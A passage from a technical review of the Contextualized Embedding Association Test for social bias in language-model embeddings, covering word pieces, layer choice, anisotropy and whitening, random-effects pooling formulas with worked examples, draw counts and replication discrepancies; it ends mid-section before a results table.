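| OPT, race and pleasantness | 0.64 | −0.09 | 0.21 |

The difference arises because the career/family names are all whole entries in BERT's vocabulary, so each name's first piece, last piece and average are the same vector. When Husse and Spitz filtered the word lists down to whole entries, they kept all of these names but had no usable words left for I1.

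Splitting can also create a spurious difference between groups. If a model splits most of the African American names and few of the European American ones, the test partly compares fragments with whole words. Fragments may resemble one another for reasons unrelated to the people with those names. Counting the pieces per word in each group would reveal the imbalance.

The two papers also disagree about which piece the original study used. Husse and Spitz write that CEAT used the first piece, but the results support Guo and Caliskan's description, which is that it used the last. Guo and Caliskan's published effect size for BERT on I1, with the same sentences for every model, is 0.98. Husse and Spitz got 0.89 with the last piece and 0.17 with the first.

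For newer models that read from left to right, there is direct evidence for the last piece. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Self-Reflection Mechanisms of LLMs through Biased Attitude Associations*, scored words for pleasantness using the internal vectors of four open-weight chat models and compared the scores with human ratings. The correlations were highest with the last piece in all four:

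| Model | First piece | Last piece | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0.41 | 0.86 | 0.79 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.37 | 0.87 | 0.76 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.71 | 0.84 | 0.80 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.37 | 0.75 | 0.63 |

### Rare names, compounds and ambiguous words

Some names are so rare that even Reddit has few examples. Husse and Spitz mention "Tanisha" and suggest using more than one year of comments. Guo and Caliskan reuse a word's sentences only if it has fewer sentences than there are draws. With 10,000 draws, a name with only 50 sentences would have each one used about 200 times. If most of those sentences are about one celebrity, the name's score mostly reflects that person. Publishing the number of sentences for every word helps readers spot this problem, especially when the rare names are all in one group.

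Compounds cause a different problem. The attribute lists for I1 include spellings such as "darkskinned", which few people use, and hyphenated terms such as "high-status". They also include "fried-chicken", a stereotype about African Americans. According to Husse and Spitz, Guo and Caliskan replaced it with "chicken" when they ran the test. "Chicken" is a poor substitute because most comments about chicken have nothing to do with the stereotype.

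Husse and Spitz kept the full compound "fried-chicken", and they say this changed the sign of GPT-2's results. Guo and Caliskan had found effect sizes of −0.19 on I1 and −0.14 on I2, a version with shorter attribute lists, while Husse and Spitz found 0.48 and 0.30. But "fried-chicken" is only one of thirteen words in its set in I1 and one of eight in I2. The treatment of word pieces more likely caused most of the change. Husse and Spitz got 0.48 and 0.30 by averaging the pieces, and when they used the last piece, as Guo and Caliskan did, both effect sizes were 0.00. A tester can check how much a doubtful word matters by dropping it and running the test again.

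Some test words have more than one meaning, such as "rose", "fly" and "cricket" in the flowers/insects lists. On Reddit, many sentences with "fly" are presumably about flying, and many with "cricket" about the sport. Such sentences add scores that have nothing to do with insects. A case-sensitive search helps to separate "Bill" from "bill", but it fails at the start of a sentence and when commenters don't use capitals. Software that labels parts of speech can remove many of the wrong sentences, and reading a few dozen sentences per word will show whether it has.

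### Which layer to use

Guo and Caliskan took vectors from the top layer of BERT, GPT and GPT-2. For ELMo, they followed the usual practice of summing the layers. The sum includes lower layers, which depend less on context, so comparisons between ELMo and the other models are harder to interpret.

*Probing Context Localization of Polysemous Words in Pre-trained Language Model Sub-Layers* (2024) explains that a word with two meanings has the same vector in both contexts just after the embedding layer, and that the vectors grow apart as later layers alter them. Because context has no influence at that first layer, running CEAT on it would give every draw the same effect size and reduce the method to an ordinary WEAT. The top layer is the natural choice for studying the effect of context, but context noise also tends to be greatest there.

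Mukherjee, Raj and colleagues (2023), in *Global Voices, Local Biases*, compared ten ways of getting a word's vector while adapting the WEAT to 24 languages. Nine used a BERT-style model and the tenth used FastText, a static embedding. For the Tagalog version of the math/arts test, which measures whether mathematics is closer to male terms than the arts are, the effect sizes from the layers were:

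| Layer | Average of pieces | First piece |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding layer | 0.26 | −0.29 |
| All layers averaged | 0.16 | −0.24 |
| Second-to-last layer | −0.03 | −0.20 |
| Last layer | −0.65 | −0.12 |

FastText gave 0.80, and BERT's start-of-sentence marker gave 0.84. Only the marker's result was statistically significant at the 5% level. With one modest success in ten attempts, the safest conclusion is that these data don't establish an association in either direction. A researcher who tried only one method could have reported a large effect.

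To choose between the methods, Mukherjee and colleagues calculated a "sensitivity" for each. They took the variance of the cosine distances between pairs of words within each word set and averaged it over the four sets in each of six tests. The embedding layer scored highest, closely followed by FastText. Because they wanted contextual vectors, they chose the next best method, which averages all the layers and all the pieces.

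Variance is a questionable basis for the choice. High variance shows that a method spreads words apart, but not that it places related words together. Anisotropy also affects variance directly. If almost all the cosines in a layer lie between 0.99 and 1, their variance must be tiny. But the effect size divides by the spread of the scores, so a layer with a small spread may still separate the two groups well.

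It is better to compare each layer with human ratings, and recent work suggests that the best layer varies from model to model. *Where Do Models Find Happiness?* (2026) found that Gemma-4-E4B encodes whether a word is pleasant or unpleasant in its early layers, while Apertus-8B builds up this information gradually through its late layers. In *Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs* (2026), the match with human ratings of pleasantness reached 0.71 at layer 6. A tester who always uses the top layer could therefore miss an association that is clearer in a lower layer. Picking the layer with the largest bias would be worse, because it would select for chance results. The tester should choose the layer in advance, using an independent task such as word similarity.

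### How anisotropy affects the test

Anisotropy can make unrelated words look almost identical. For example, if three arrows on a map point east (1, 0), north (0, 1) and west (−1, 0), the cosine is 0 between east and north and −1 between east and west. If all three vectors gain the same large third entry, becoming (1, 0, 10), (0, 1, 10) and (−1, 0, 10), the cosine rises to 100/101 = 0.990 between east and north and to 99/101 = 0.980 between east and west.

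This kind of anisotropy does not change the WEAT effect size. If c is the original cosine, the new one is (c + 100)/101, so every association score becomes 101 times smaller. The standard deviation shrinks by the same factor, so the two changes cancel. Subtracting the average vector from every vector would also remove the shared entry.

The harmful case is a direction in which words differ a great deal for reasons unrelated to the association. Suppose that the first entry of each vector represents meaning, positive for career and negative for family, and that the second represents how common the word is. Over a large sample of words, both entries average zero, but the first has a standard deviation of 1 and the second has a standard deviation of 10. Consider three words:

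- a career word, (1, 3)
- a family word, (−1, −3)
- a name, (1, −3)

The name is closer in meaning to the career word, but its cosine with that word is (1 − 9)/10 = −0.8, while its cosine with the family word is 0.8. Its association score is therefore −1.6, because the difference in frequency outweighs the similarity in meaning.

Whitening rescales the vectors so that they vary equally in every direction. Here we divide each entry by its standard deviation, which gives (1, 0.3), (−1, −0.3) and (1, −0.3). The name's cosine is now 0.91/1.09 = 0.83 with the career word and −0.83 with the family word, so its association score is 1.67.

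In a real model, the directions of greatest variation don't line up with the entries, so the calculation needs a matrix:

z = Σ^(−1/2) (x − μ)

Here x is the original vector, μ is the average of a large reference sample of vectors, and Σ is the sample's covariance matrix, which records how the entries vary separately and together. The formula subtracts the average from x, rotates the result onto the perpendicular directions along which the sample varies, divides by the sample's standard deviation in each direction, and rotates back.

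This version is called ZCA whitening, and it changes the original vectors less than any other form of whitening. But an association test gives the same result with any form of whitening based on the same Σ, because the forms differ only by a rotation of all the vectors, which leaves the cosines between them unchanged.

Whitening can also magnify noise and reduce meaning, as it would have if the second entry in the example had represented meaning and the first had been noise. Using it assumes that directions with unusually large variance deserve less weight, and this assumption has to be checked for each model.

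### What whitening does to published tests

Ono, Ross and Saiki (2026), in *Calibrating WEAT Against Anisotropy*, applied ZCA whitening to the ten standard WEATs in seven models. For the five contextual models, they averaged each word's last-layer vectors over up to 20 Wikipedia sentences and ran the ordinary WEAT, not CEAT, on the averages. They estimated μ and Σ from up to 100,000 reference samples per model.

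Before whitening, the average cosine between random vectors ranged from 0.059 in word2vec to 0.997 in GPT-2. Afterwards it was 0.04 or less in every model. To see whether the new cosines were also more meaningful, they compared them with human similarity ratings. The table gives the rank correlations for WordSim-353, a standard list of word pairs, and the effect sizes for the career/family test. RoBERTa is a variant of BERT, and the SimCSE models are versions with extra training to spread sentence vectors apart:

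| Model | Average cosine before | WordSim-353, before → after | Career/family, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| word2vec | 0.059 | 0.686 → 0.661 | 1.89 → 1.81 |
| GloVe | 0.192 | 0.477 → 0.586 | 1.72 → 1.63 |
| SimCSE-BERT | 0.386 | 0.718 → 0.734 | 1.55 → 1.12 |
| SimCSE-RoBERTa | 0.475 | 0.536 → 0.532 | 1.61 → 0.99 |
| BERT | 0.821 | 0.560 → 0.658 | 0.99 → 1.21 |
| RoBERTa | 0.954 | 0.446 → 0.559 | 1.44 → 1.17 |
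| GPT-2 | 0.997 | 0.263 → 0.620 | 0.30 → 0.59 |

The case for whitening is strongest for GPT-2. Before whitening, its cosine similarities barely matched human judgement, and its effect size for musical instruments against weapons on pleasantness was −0.87, meaning that weapons were more strongly associated with pleasantness than instruments were. Whitening changed this effect size to 1.05 and also changed the results on the math/arts and science/arts tests from negative to positive.

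Across the 70 combinations of model and test, 12 results lost statistical significance and 10 gained it. Eight of the 12 losses were in the three tests of European American and African American names. BERT's results, for example, lost significance on all three. Ono and colleagues conclude that anisotropy can both exaggerate and hide associations, so an uncorrected result is neither an upper nor a lower limit on the association.

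The evidence that the whitened results are correct is weaker for the other models. If anisotropy caused the changes, the most anisotropic models should change the most, but RoBERTa changed significance on only one test, while word2vec, which had little anisotropy to correct, changed on three. Whitening also made word2vec match the WordSim-353 ratings slightly less well and reduced its effect size on the math/arts test from 0.97 to 0.09. It may have removed a real association there. BERT and both SimCSE models also did worse on a sentence similarity benchmark after whitening.

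Ono and colleagues did not compare the whitened associations with outside facts, as Caliskan and colleagues had done with employment statistics. They also did not test how far the results depend on the reference text or on the small constant added to keep the calculation stable. Their advice to report whitened results alongside the original ones is sound. They expect the method to work with CEAT too, but its effect there is uncertain, because CEAT uses vectors from single sentences and whitening could magnify the context noise in them.

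Anisotropy still appears in newer open-weight models. *Kronecker Embeddings* (2026) measured it in six large models and found about 60 times as much in OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B as in the next most anisotropic model. In *Learning to Look at the Other Side* (2025), the average cosine between words in Llama models rose sharply at the second layer and then fell, so a correction estimated at one layer may not suit another.

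*Kronecker Embeddings* handles the problem by subtracting the average vector before calculating cosines, which removes a shared direction but leaves the variances unequal. Zhang and colleagues avoid cosines by training a linear classifier to separate 25 pleasant words from 25 unpleasant ones, then scoring other vectors by how far they lie along the learned direction. This method needs a new classifier for every association, and the result is no longer a WEAT.

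*Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment via Safety-Direction Penalty* (2026) uses whitened cosines to compare two directions inside a language model, with a separate covariance matrix for each layer. It estimates each matrix from only 600 vectors. These can vary in at most 599 directions, while the vectors of most current models have thousands of entries. In the remaining directions, the estimated variance is zero, and the scaling depends entirely on the small constant that the researchers add. Anyone who whitens vectors for CEAT therefore needs a reference sample many times larger than the number of entries in each vector.

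## Pooling the effect sizes with random-effects weights

Once every word has its pool of vectors, the tester can calculate thousands of effect sizes, each from one draw of vectors. CEAT treats each draw as a separate study and pools the effect sizes into the combined effect size (CES) with a method that medical researchers and psychologists developed for combining studies.

### The algorithm

1. Choose the number of draws, N. Guo and Caliskan use 10,000.
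2. For every word in the test, pick one vector at random from its pool. If the word has at least N sentences, pick without replacement, so that no sentence appears in two draws. If it has fewer, pick with replacement.
3. Calculate the association scores of the target words from these vectors, and then the effect size ES_i, where i is the number of the draw.
4. Square the standard deviation of the same scores. The result is the within-draw variance, V_i.
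5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until there are N effect sizes and N variances.
6. Estimate from them how much the effect sizes vary between draws.
7. Give each draw a weight, take the weighted mean of the effect sizes, and calculate its standard error and p-value.

Extracting the vectors takes almost all the computing time. The career/family test has 32 words, so 10,000 draws need up to 320,000 vectors, while the pooling is simple arithmetic. Guo and Caliskan run each test twice, once with sentences randomly selected afresh for each model and once with the same sentences for all four models. They also calculate the ordinary WEAT p-value of each draw, but use it only to colour their histograms.

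### Fixed-effect and random-effects models

A meta-analysis needs each study's effect size and sampling variance. The sampling variance describes how much the effect size would vary if researchers repeated the study with new participants, so it is smaller for larger studies. For example, a trial of a reading programme with 1,000 pupils might find an effect size of 0.2 with a sampling variance of 0.004, while another trial with 100 pupils might find an effect size of 0.5 with a sampling variance of 0.04.

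A fixed-effect model assumes that the programme has one true effect and that the trials differ only through luck in which pupils took part. The most precise estimate then weights each trial by 1 divided by its variance, which gives weights of 250 and 25:

(250 × 0.2 + 25 × 0.5) / 275 = 0.23

The large trial gets 91% of the weight.

A random-effects model assumes that the true effect differs from place to place, and the analyst wants the average over all such places. Even a trial with a million pupils would measure the effect in only one place, so it should not dominate the average. The model therefore adds the variance of the true effects to each trial's sampling variance. If the variance of the true effects is 0.05, the totals are 0.054 and 0.09, the weights are 18.5 and 11.1, and the pooled effect size is 0.31. The large trial has five eighths of the weight. As the variance between places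 grows, the weights become more nearly equal and the pooled effect size approaches the plain mean, 0.35.

If the true effects don't vary at all, the added term is zero and the two calculations give the same result. A guide from ERIM, the management research institute of Erasmus University Rotterdam, gives this as a reason always to choose random effects. However, *A basic introduction to fixed-effect and random-effects models for meta-analysis* (2010) warns that people may treat the models as interchangeable because their formulas are similar, even though their assumptions are fundamentally different. The fixed-effect model estimates a single effect shared by all the studies, while the random-effects model estimates the mean of a distribution of effects.

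Guo and Caliskan chose random effects because they expect the effect size to change with the sentences. This is the right choice because BERT's vectors differ from one set of sentences to another. A fixed-effect model would treat a draw of 1.79 and a draw of −0.82 as imperfect measurements of the same quantity. They cite several sources for the method, including Borenstein, Hedges and Rothstein's *Meta-Analysis* (2007), a guide to the two models.

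The analogy between draws and studies is weaker for sampling variance. A trial's effect size has sampling variance because its pupils are a sample, but it is not obvious what the equivalent is for a draw. The published formulas use V_i for this variance.

### The formulas

The calculation starts with the weights that a fixed-effect analysis would use:

W_i = 1 / V_i

These weights go into a measure of how far apart the effect sizes are, known as Cochran's Q:

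Q = Σ W_i ES_i² − (Σ W_i ES_i)² / Σ W_i

Each Σ is a sum over all N draws. Q is the weighted sum of the squared distances between the effect sizes and their fixed-effect mean. If the V_i were true sampling variances and nothing else made the effect sizes differ, Q would be about N − 1 on average. A larger Q indicates that the true effects vary too.

Q is a weighted sum, so a further quantity is needed to convert the excess over N − 1 into a variance:

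c = Σ W_i − Σ W_i² / Σ W_i

The between-draw variance is then

σ²_between = (Q − (N − 1)) / c if Q is at least N − 1, and 0 otherwise

Q can fall below N − 1 by chance, and the variance estimate is then set to zero because a variance can't be negative. This method is called the DerSimonian–Laird estimator. Guo and Caliskan describe it as following the same principle as the analysis of variance, which also separates variation within groups from variation between them.

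The final weights combine the two variances, and the combined effect size is the weighted mean:

v_i = 1 / (V_i + σ²_between)

CES = Σ v_i ES_i / Σ v_i

Its standard error (SE) and p-value are

SE = √(1 / Σ v_i)

p = 2 × [1 − Φ(|CES / SE|)]

Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. Because Φ(1.96) is 0.975, a CES 1.96 standard errors from zero has a p-value of 0.05. The factor of 2 makes the test two-tailed, which Guo and Caliskan wanted because some of their combined effect sizes are negative. Husse and Spitz found it unclear which version the published results use, and followed the two-tailed formula in their replication.

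### Pooling the three draws

The three constructed draws with two words in each group give the following values:

| Draw | ES | V | W = 1/V | Share of weight, fixed-effect | Share of weight, random-effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.789 | 0.00050 | 2,000 | 17% | 33% |
| 2 | 1.069 | 0.00035 | 2,857 | 25% | 33% |
| 3 | −0.816 | 0.00015 | 6,667 | 58% | 33% |

The W column sums to 11,524. The first term of Q is 14,110 and the second is 123, so Q is 13,987, where draws that differed only by their V would have given about 2. The conversion factor c is 11,524 − 4,912 = 6,612, and therefore

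σ²_between = (13,987 − 2) / 6,612 = 2.12

Beside 2.12, the V values hardly count. Draw 1 has a total of 2.1158 and draw 3 has 2.1154, so every v_i is 0.473 to three decimal places and the weights are practically equal. The rest follows quickly:

- CES = 0.68
- SE = √(1/1.418) = 0.84
- p = 0.42

This CES differs from the plain mean of the three effect sizes by less than 0.0001.

Fixed-effect weights would have given a combined effect size of 0.10. Draw 3 would have outweighed the other two combined, only because its four scores happen to lie closest to one another. The standard error would have been 0.009 and the p-value about 2 × 10⁻²⁸, which indicates near certainty although the three draws disagree on the direction of the association. The random-effects p-value of 0.42 is a much more reasonable summary of these results.

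### What the within-draw variance measures

Random-effects weights are meant to give imprecise studies less influence. In the published formulas, though, V_i is the square of the effect size's denominator, not a measure of how precise the effect size is.

In a trial that measures IQ, the equivalent of V would be the variance of the participants' scores. IQ tests have a standard deviation of 15, so V would be about 225 whether the trial had ten participants or ten thousand. A large trial is precise because it has many participants, and V does not take that number into account.

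The usual formula does. For a standardised mean difference d between groups of n₁ and n₂ participants, R Documentation's *compute_smd_var* gives the method of the statisticians Hedges and Olkin. (It prints the square root, which is the standard error.) The variance is

(n₁ + n₂) / (n₁n₂) + d² / (2(n₁ + n₂))

Eight words in each group and a d of 0.6 give 16/64 + 0.36/32 = 0.26. The V values in the example are hundreds of times smaller, but it matters more that they are a different kind of quantity.

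The usual formula contains no standard deviation because dividing by it to get the effect size cancels it out. If the scores within each group have standard deviation s, the difference between the two group means has a sampling variance of s²(1/n₁ + 1/n₂). The effect size is that difference divided by s, so its variance is divided by s², which leaves 1/n₁ + 1/n₂, the first term of the formula. The second term accounts for s being an estimate. The WEAT divides by the standard deviation of all the scores together, so the formula fits it only approximately, but the cancellation works the same way. CEAT pools effect sizes, which are unitless, so V is on the wrong scale. V would suit the raw differences in means, which were 0.04, 0.02 and −0.01 in the three draws.

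The mismatch has a strange consequence. Suppose that a researcher writes the cosines as percentages, so that the scores in draw 1 become 5, 3, −1 and 1. Each effect size stays the same, because its numerator and denominator both grow by a factor of 100. But V grows by a factor of 10,000, and CEAT adds it to a between-draw variance that has no units:

| Cosines written as | V in draw 1 | Effect sizes | Between-draw variance | CES | p |
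|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ordinary values | 0.0005 | 1.79, 1.07, −0.82 | 2.12 | 0.68 | 0.42 |
| ten times those values | 0.05 | 1.79, 1.07, −0.82 | 2.09 | 0.67 | 0.42 |
| percentages | 5 | 1.79, 1.07, −0.82 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.91 |

In the last row, Q is only 1.4, which is below N − 1, so the floor sets the between-draw variance to zero. The combined effect size then falls to its fixed-effect value, even though the words, sentences and model are the same. Nobody running CEAT would normally use percentages, but the combined effect size should not depend on that choice. A tester who replaced cosine similarity with the dot product, which has no upper limit, could run into the same problem without noticing.

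The geometry of a model can also rescale the cosines. In the example with the map arrows, anisotropy divides every score by 101, and therefore V by 10,201, without changing the effect size. Ono and colleagues found that the cosines between random vectors have a standard deviation of 0.068 in BERT and 0.003 in GPT-2. If the association scores vary in proportion, V is about 500 times as large in BERT as in GPT-2, but this does not make an effect size from GPT-2 500 times as precise.

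Dobrzeniecka and Urbaniak object that the WEAT averages the cosines into one score per word before it takes the standard deviation, which discards information about sample size. V has the same defect, since eight attribute words could produce the same V as eight hundred. As Schröder and colleagues note, a small V also makes the effect size more extreme for a given gap between the groups. Weighting by 1/V gives the draws with the smallest V the most weight.

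### Why the usual variance formula is not a simple fix

One might replace V_i with the usual formula and leave the rest of the algorithm alone. This removes the dependence on units, but it creates other problems. The table shows what it would do to the three draws, with the WEAT effect size in place of d:

| Weights | Shares of draws 1, 2 and 3 | Pooled effect size |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed-effect, 1/V | 17%, 25%, 58% | 0.10 |
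| CEAT as published | 33%, 33%, 33% | 0.68 |
| Random-effects with the usual variance formula | 30%, 34%, 36% | 0.61 |
| Equal | 33%, 33%, 33% | 0.68 |

The result drops to 0.61 because the usual variance formula contains d². Draws with large effects get larger variances and so less weight, which pulls the pooled value toward zero. *Evaluation of various estimators for standardized mean difference in meta-analysis* (2021) notes that conventional variance estimates in meta-analysis depend on the effect size, so a pooled result may be biased even when the small-sample correction makes each study's estimate unbiased.

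A more basic objection is that the usual variance formula estimates how much the effect size would vary with new participants, which in a WEAT means new words. CEAT uses the same sixteen names in every draw and changes only the sentences. In the earlier example of context noise, the difference in means had a standard deviation of 0.015 across draws, and the scores had a standard deviation of 0.039. The variance of the effect sizes would therefore be no more than about (0.015/0.039)² = 0.15, whereas the usual formula gives at least 0.25 for eight names per group. Q would usually fall below N − 1, and the algorithm would set the between-draw variance to zero even though the effect sizes do vary with context.

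The effect size for a given set of vectors has no sampling error. If the aim is to estimate the average effect size over random selections of sentences, every draw is an equally good observation, so the natural estimate is the unweighted mean.

### Why the published results survive

In practice, CEAT arrives at almost exactly that plain mean. The reason is easiest to see when V is the same in every draw. Let S² be the ordinary sample variance of the N effect sizes. Then every W_i is 1/V, and

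- Q = (N − 1) S² / V
- c = (N − 1) / V
- σ²_between = S² − V

CEAT assigns each draw a total variance of V + (S² − V) = S². V cancels, so for any V smaller than S², CEAT returns the plain mean with a standard error of S/√N. If V is too small, the estimate of the between-draw variance is larger by the same amount.

Real draws have unequal values of V, so the cancellation is not exact, but it appears to be close in the published results. On C5, a test of European American and African American names on pleasantness, Guo and Caliskan give a combined effect size of 0.02 for BERT, with a p-value below 10⁻⁷. They rounded the effect size down and the p-value up. If they rounded the p-value to the next power of ten, the standard error is between 0.0035 and 0.0056. Squaring the standard error and multiplying by the number of draws, 10,000, gives a typical total variance per draw between 0.12 and 0.32.

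The share of V in this total is probably tiny. A name's score on C5 combines its cosines with eight pleasant and eight unpleasant words. If these varied independently by the 0.068 that Ono and colleagues measured in BERT, V would be

0.068² × (1/8 + 1/8) = 0.0012

This figure is rough, since the cosines are not independent and the measurements come from Wikipedia text instead of Reddit comments. But it is at most about 1% of the total, and weights that differ by about 1% would change the combined effect size by a few thousandths. GPT-2's V would be even smaller.

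The published combined effect sizes can therefore stand as averages over draws, but the formulas don't support describing v_i as a weight that reflects how precisely each effect size was measured. Guo and Caliskan contrast their method with earlier work that reported the unweighted mean over a few selected contexts. Since CEAT's weights make almost no difference, its improvement over that work comes from covering thousands of natural contexts.

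The estimate of the spread needs more care than the mean, because the ratios between the V values affect the between-draw variance however small the values are. If every V were a million times smaller, Q and c would both be a million times larger, and Q/c would stay the same. In the three draws, the formula gives a variance of 2.12, while the ordinary sample variance is 1.81. The formula gives draw 3 the most weight in the fixed-effect mean, which leaves draws 1 and 2 far from that mean and raises the standard error from 0.78 to 0.84. The size of the distortion in a real test depends on whether draws with a small V tend to have unusual effect sizes. Reporting the ordinary standard deviation of the effect sizes, along with their histogram, avoids this distortion.

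V can also matter when the effect sizes hardly vary. At BERT's embedding layer, where context has no influence, all the draws have the same effect size. Q and the between-draw variance are then zero, so the standard error depends entirely on V, even though repeating the test would give the same answer. Template sentences could come close to this situation.

Later studies use the weights as published. *How Gender Debiasing Affects Internal Model Representations, and Why It Matters* (2022) applies them to the career/family test, and Husse and Spitz restate them in the appendix to their review. *Mitigating Gender Bias in Distilled Language Models via Counterfactual Role Reversal* (2022) uses Guo and Caliskan's code, with its default of 10,000 draws, on the three gender tests.

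The analysis above concerns the formulas in the paper, which the code may not match. Users can test any CEAT implementation by multiplying all the cosines by 100 and rerunning the pooling step on the same draws. If the combined effect size changes, the weights depend on the units. Comparing the original result with the plain mean of the effect sizes then shows whether this matters for the test in question.

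## How many contexts are enough

A combined effect size can be imprecise because the tester made too few draws or because the words' pools hold too few sentences. The two are easy to confuse because Guo and Caliskan make 10,000 draws and, for every word with enough sentences, use a new sentence in each draw. Husse and Spitz cite Guo and Caliskan as finding that testers can adjust the number of collected comments to their resources, but that finding was about the number of draws.

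### What more draws can fix

In the constructed example with two words in each group, the effect sizes of the 81 possible combinations average 0.93, compared with 0.68 for the three original draws. If a tester treats these scores as the pool and keeps drawing from it, the mean of the draws approaches 0.93.

If we change one sentence so that the first word scores 0.02 instead of 0.05, the 81 effect sizes average 0.70, and the average of a million draws would settle there too. However many draws we take, we can't tell whether 0.70 or the earlier average is closer to the average over the whole corpus.

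The total error therefore has two parts. Simulation error is the gap between the mean of the draws and the exact average for the pool. Pool error is the gap between the pool's average and the average for the corpus. Simulation error has a typical size of

S / √N

where S is the standard deviation of the effect sizes across draws. With S = 0.4, this gives:

| Draws | Simulation error |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.04 |
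| 1,000 | 0.013 |
| 1,600 | 0.01 |
| 10,000 | 0.004 |
| 40,000 | 0.002 |

About 95% of runs fall within two simulation errors of the pool's average, and halving the error takes four times as many draws. A spread of 0.4 is realistic for BERT, because its published p-value on C5 implies a spread between about 0.35 and 0.57. Every effect size lies between −2 and 2, so the spread can't exceed 2 in any model, and the simulation error with 10,000 draws is at most 0.02.

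Pool error is also at most about S/√n for a pool with n sentences per word. Such a pool allows n draws that share no sentences, and the mean of those draws would differ from the corpus average by about this much. Averaging over all possible combinations of the same sentences can only reduce the error. With S = 0.4, the limit is 0.04 for 100 sentences per word and 0.004 for 10,000.

S/√N covers both errors when no sentence repeats, but only the first when sentences do repeat. Suppose that, in the earlier example of context noise, all eight names in one group have only 50 sentences each. The noise in a name's score has a standard deviation of 0.03, so the group's mean varies by 0.03/√8 = 0.011 from draw to draw. Dividing by the typical standard deviation of the scores, 0.039, gives 0.27 on the effect size scale. Averaging over 50 sentences reduces this to 0.27/√50 = 0.04. That is ten times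 the simulation error of 10,000 draws, and adding more draws does not reduce it.

These limits apply when the sentences are independent. Comments from the same Reddit thread share a topic and often vocabulary, so 1,000 comments from ten threads may contain little more information than a few dozen from separate threads.

### A thousand draws against ten thousand

Guo and Caliskan repeated all 14 of their tests on all four models with 1,000 draws. The results hardly changed. BERT's effect size on the career/family test was 0.91 with 1,000 draws and 0.92 with 10,000. The largest change among the 56 results was 0.06, and the average was 0.014. With a spread of 0.4, two independent runs of these sizes should typically differ by 0.4 × √(1/1,000 + 1/10,000) = 0.013, so the square-root rule accounts for the changes well.

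Five results were significant at the 5% level with 10,000 draws but not with 1,000. The paper's text lists them as C10 for BERT, C4 for GPT, and C7, I3 and I4 for GPT-2. I3 and I4 are mistakes, because the table of results gives GPT-2 effect sizes of 0.36 on I3 and −0.26 on I4, both with p-values below 10⁻³⁰. The tests that lost significance were I1 (p = 0.06) and I2 (p = 0.26).

All five effect sizes were between −0.02 and 0.02 with 10,000 draws. An effect of 0.02 is five times a simulation error of 0.004 but only 1.6 times an error of 0.013, so the loss of significance comes from the number of draws and is not evidence about the models.

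For borderline cases, Guo and Caliskan advise adding 500 draws at a time. Going from 1,000 to 1,500 draws reduces the simulation error by 18%, but going from 10,000 to 10,500 reduces it by only 2%. Testers should choose a target error in advance and stop when they reach it. Stopping as soon as the p-value falls below 0.05 would produce too many significant results, because each new check gives it another chance to do so by luck.

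### Random against fixed sentences

Guo and Caliskan used 10,000 draws both for the version with random sentences for each model and for the version with one fixed set for all four. They write that the two versions "lead to low variance in corresponding bias scores". For BERT, this is hard to accept:

| Test | Random sentences | Fixed sentences |
|---|---|---|
| C1, flowers/insects and pleasantness | 0.97 | 0.64 |
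| C2, instruments/weapons and pleasantness | 0.94 | 0.54 |
| C6, career/family | 0.92 | 0.41 |
| C8, science/arts | −0.07 | 0.17 |
| I2, intersectional stereotypes | 0.67 | 1.00 |

On the career/family test, BERT's effect is large by Cohen's labels with one set of sentences and small with the other. Its lead over GPT-2 shrinks from 0.56 to 0.07. Across all four models, eight of the 56 results change sign. The next table compares these changes with those from using ten times as many draws, as averages over the 14 tests:

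| Model | Average change, 1,000 to 10,000 draws | Average change, random to fixed | Largest change, random to fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ELMo | 0.008 | 0.06 | 0.18 |
| BERT | 0.013 | 0.22 | 0.51 |
| GPT | 0.015 | 0.09 | 0.32 |
| GPT-2 | 0.021 | 0.13 | 0.31 |

Random variation in which sentences were chosen can't explain the difference in results for BERT. With a spread of 0.4, two independent samples of 10,000 sentences per word should give results about 0.006 apart. Even with the largest possible spread, the difference would be 0.03. Reuse of a few sentences is also an unlikely cause, because the career/family names are common.

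The pattern across models also suggests that the changes between random and fixed sentences aren't due to chance. Guo and Caliskan report that effect sizes vary most from draw to draw in GPT-2, followed by GPT, BERT and ELMo. The changes from adding draws follow the same order, as expected if they come from random sampling. But between random and fixed sentences, BERT changes far more than GPT-2 and GPT, even though its effect sizes vary less from draw to draw.

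The additional tests show the same thing. They compare six groups of names, defined by gender and by European, African or Mexican American background, in every possible pairing. Nine pairings compare a male group with a female group on career and family. In BERT, the association of male names with career was weaker with the fixed sentences in all nine, and its average fell from 0.65 with random sentences to 0.34 with fixed ones. In ELMo, the average was 1.06 with random sentences and 1.07 with fixed ones. The nine tests share their attribute words and many of their names, so they aren't independent confirmations. But the average effect nearly halved in BERT and barely changed in ELMo, which suggests a systematic difference in how the BERT vectors were made.

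The paper describes no such difference. The two versions might have cut the comments to different lengths, or the extraction code for BERT might have changed between runs. One of the samples might also not have been random, perhaps because it came from a few busy threads. Results from other researchers help to show which version is unusual.

### Replications

Husse and Spitz sampled their own 10,000 Reddit comments per word and ran six of the original tests on three of the original models. They used the published values for the fixed-sentence results. For their main results, they averaged the vectors of a word's pieces, whereas the original study used the vector of the last piece.

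They conclude that their results "differ only marginally" from the originals and attribute the variation to random sampling, except for GPT-2's change of sign on I1 and I2. This is roughly fair for ELMo, where the average difference is 0.10. For BERT the average difference is 0.26. Its effect size on I1 is 0.98 in the original and 0.54 in the replication. On C9, which tests whether mental or physical illness is more strongly associated with being temporary, it falls from 0.40 to 0.02. Random sampling of 10,000 comments could not produce gaps of this size.

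Most of the gap comes from the choice of word piece. When Husse and Spitz used the last piece, BERT's effect size on C9 rose to 0.32, and the average difference over the six tests fell from 0.26 to 0.09. Some of the rest may come from changes to the word lists. Husse and Spitz added a word to each attribute list for C9, although they found this made little difference. In the career/family test, they used singular forms of four family words, such as "parent" for "parents".

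GPT-2's effect size on the career/family test is 0.36 with random sentences and 0.34 with fixed ones, but Husse and Spitz got 0.02 or 0.03 with all three ways of handling word pieces. Four singular nouns seem unlikely to remove the whole effect. Nobody has explained the difference, so GPT-2's association between male names and careers should count as unconfirmed.

A later rerun agrees much more closely. Doan, Chu and colleagues (2024), in *Fairness Definitions in Language Models Explained*, ran CEAT on BERT as an illustration for a survey of fairness measures. Here are the BERT results side by side, with a dash where a study did not run the test:

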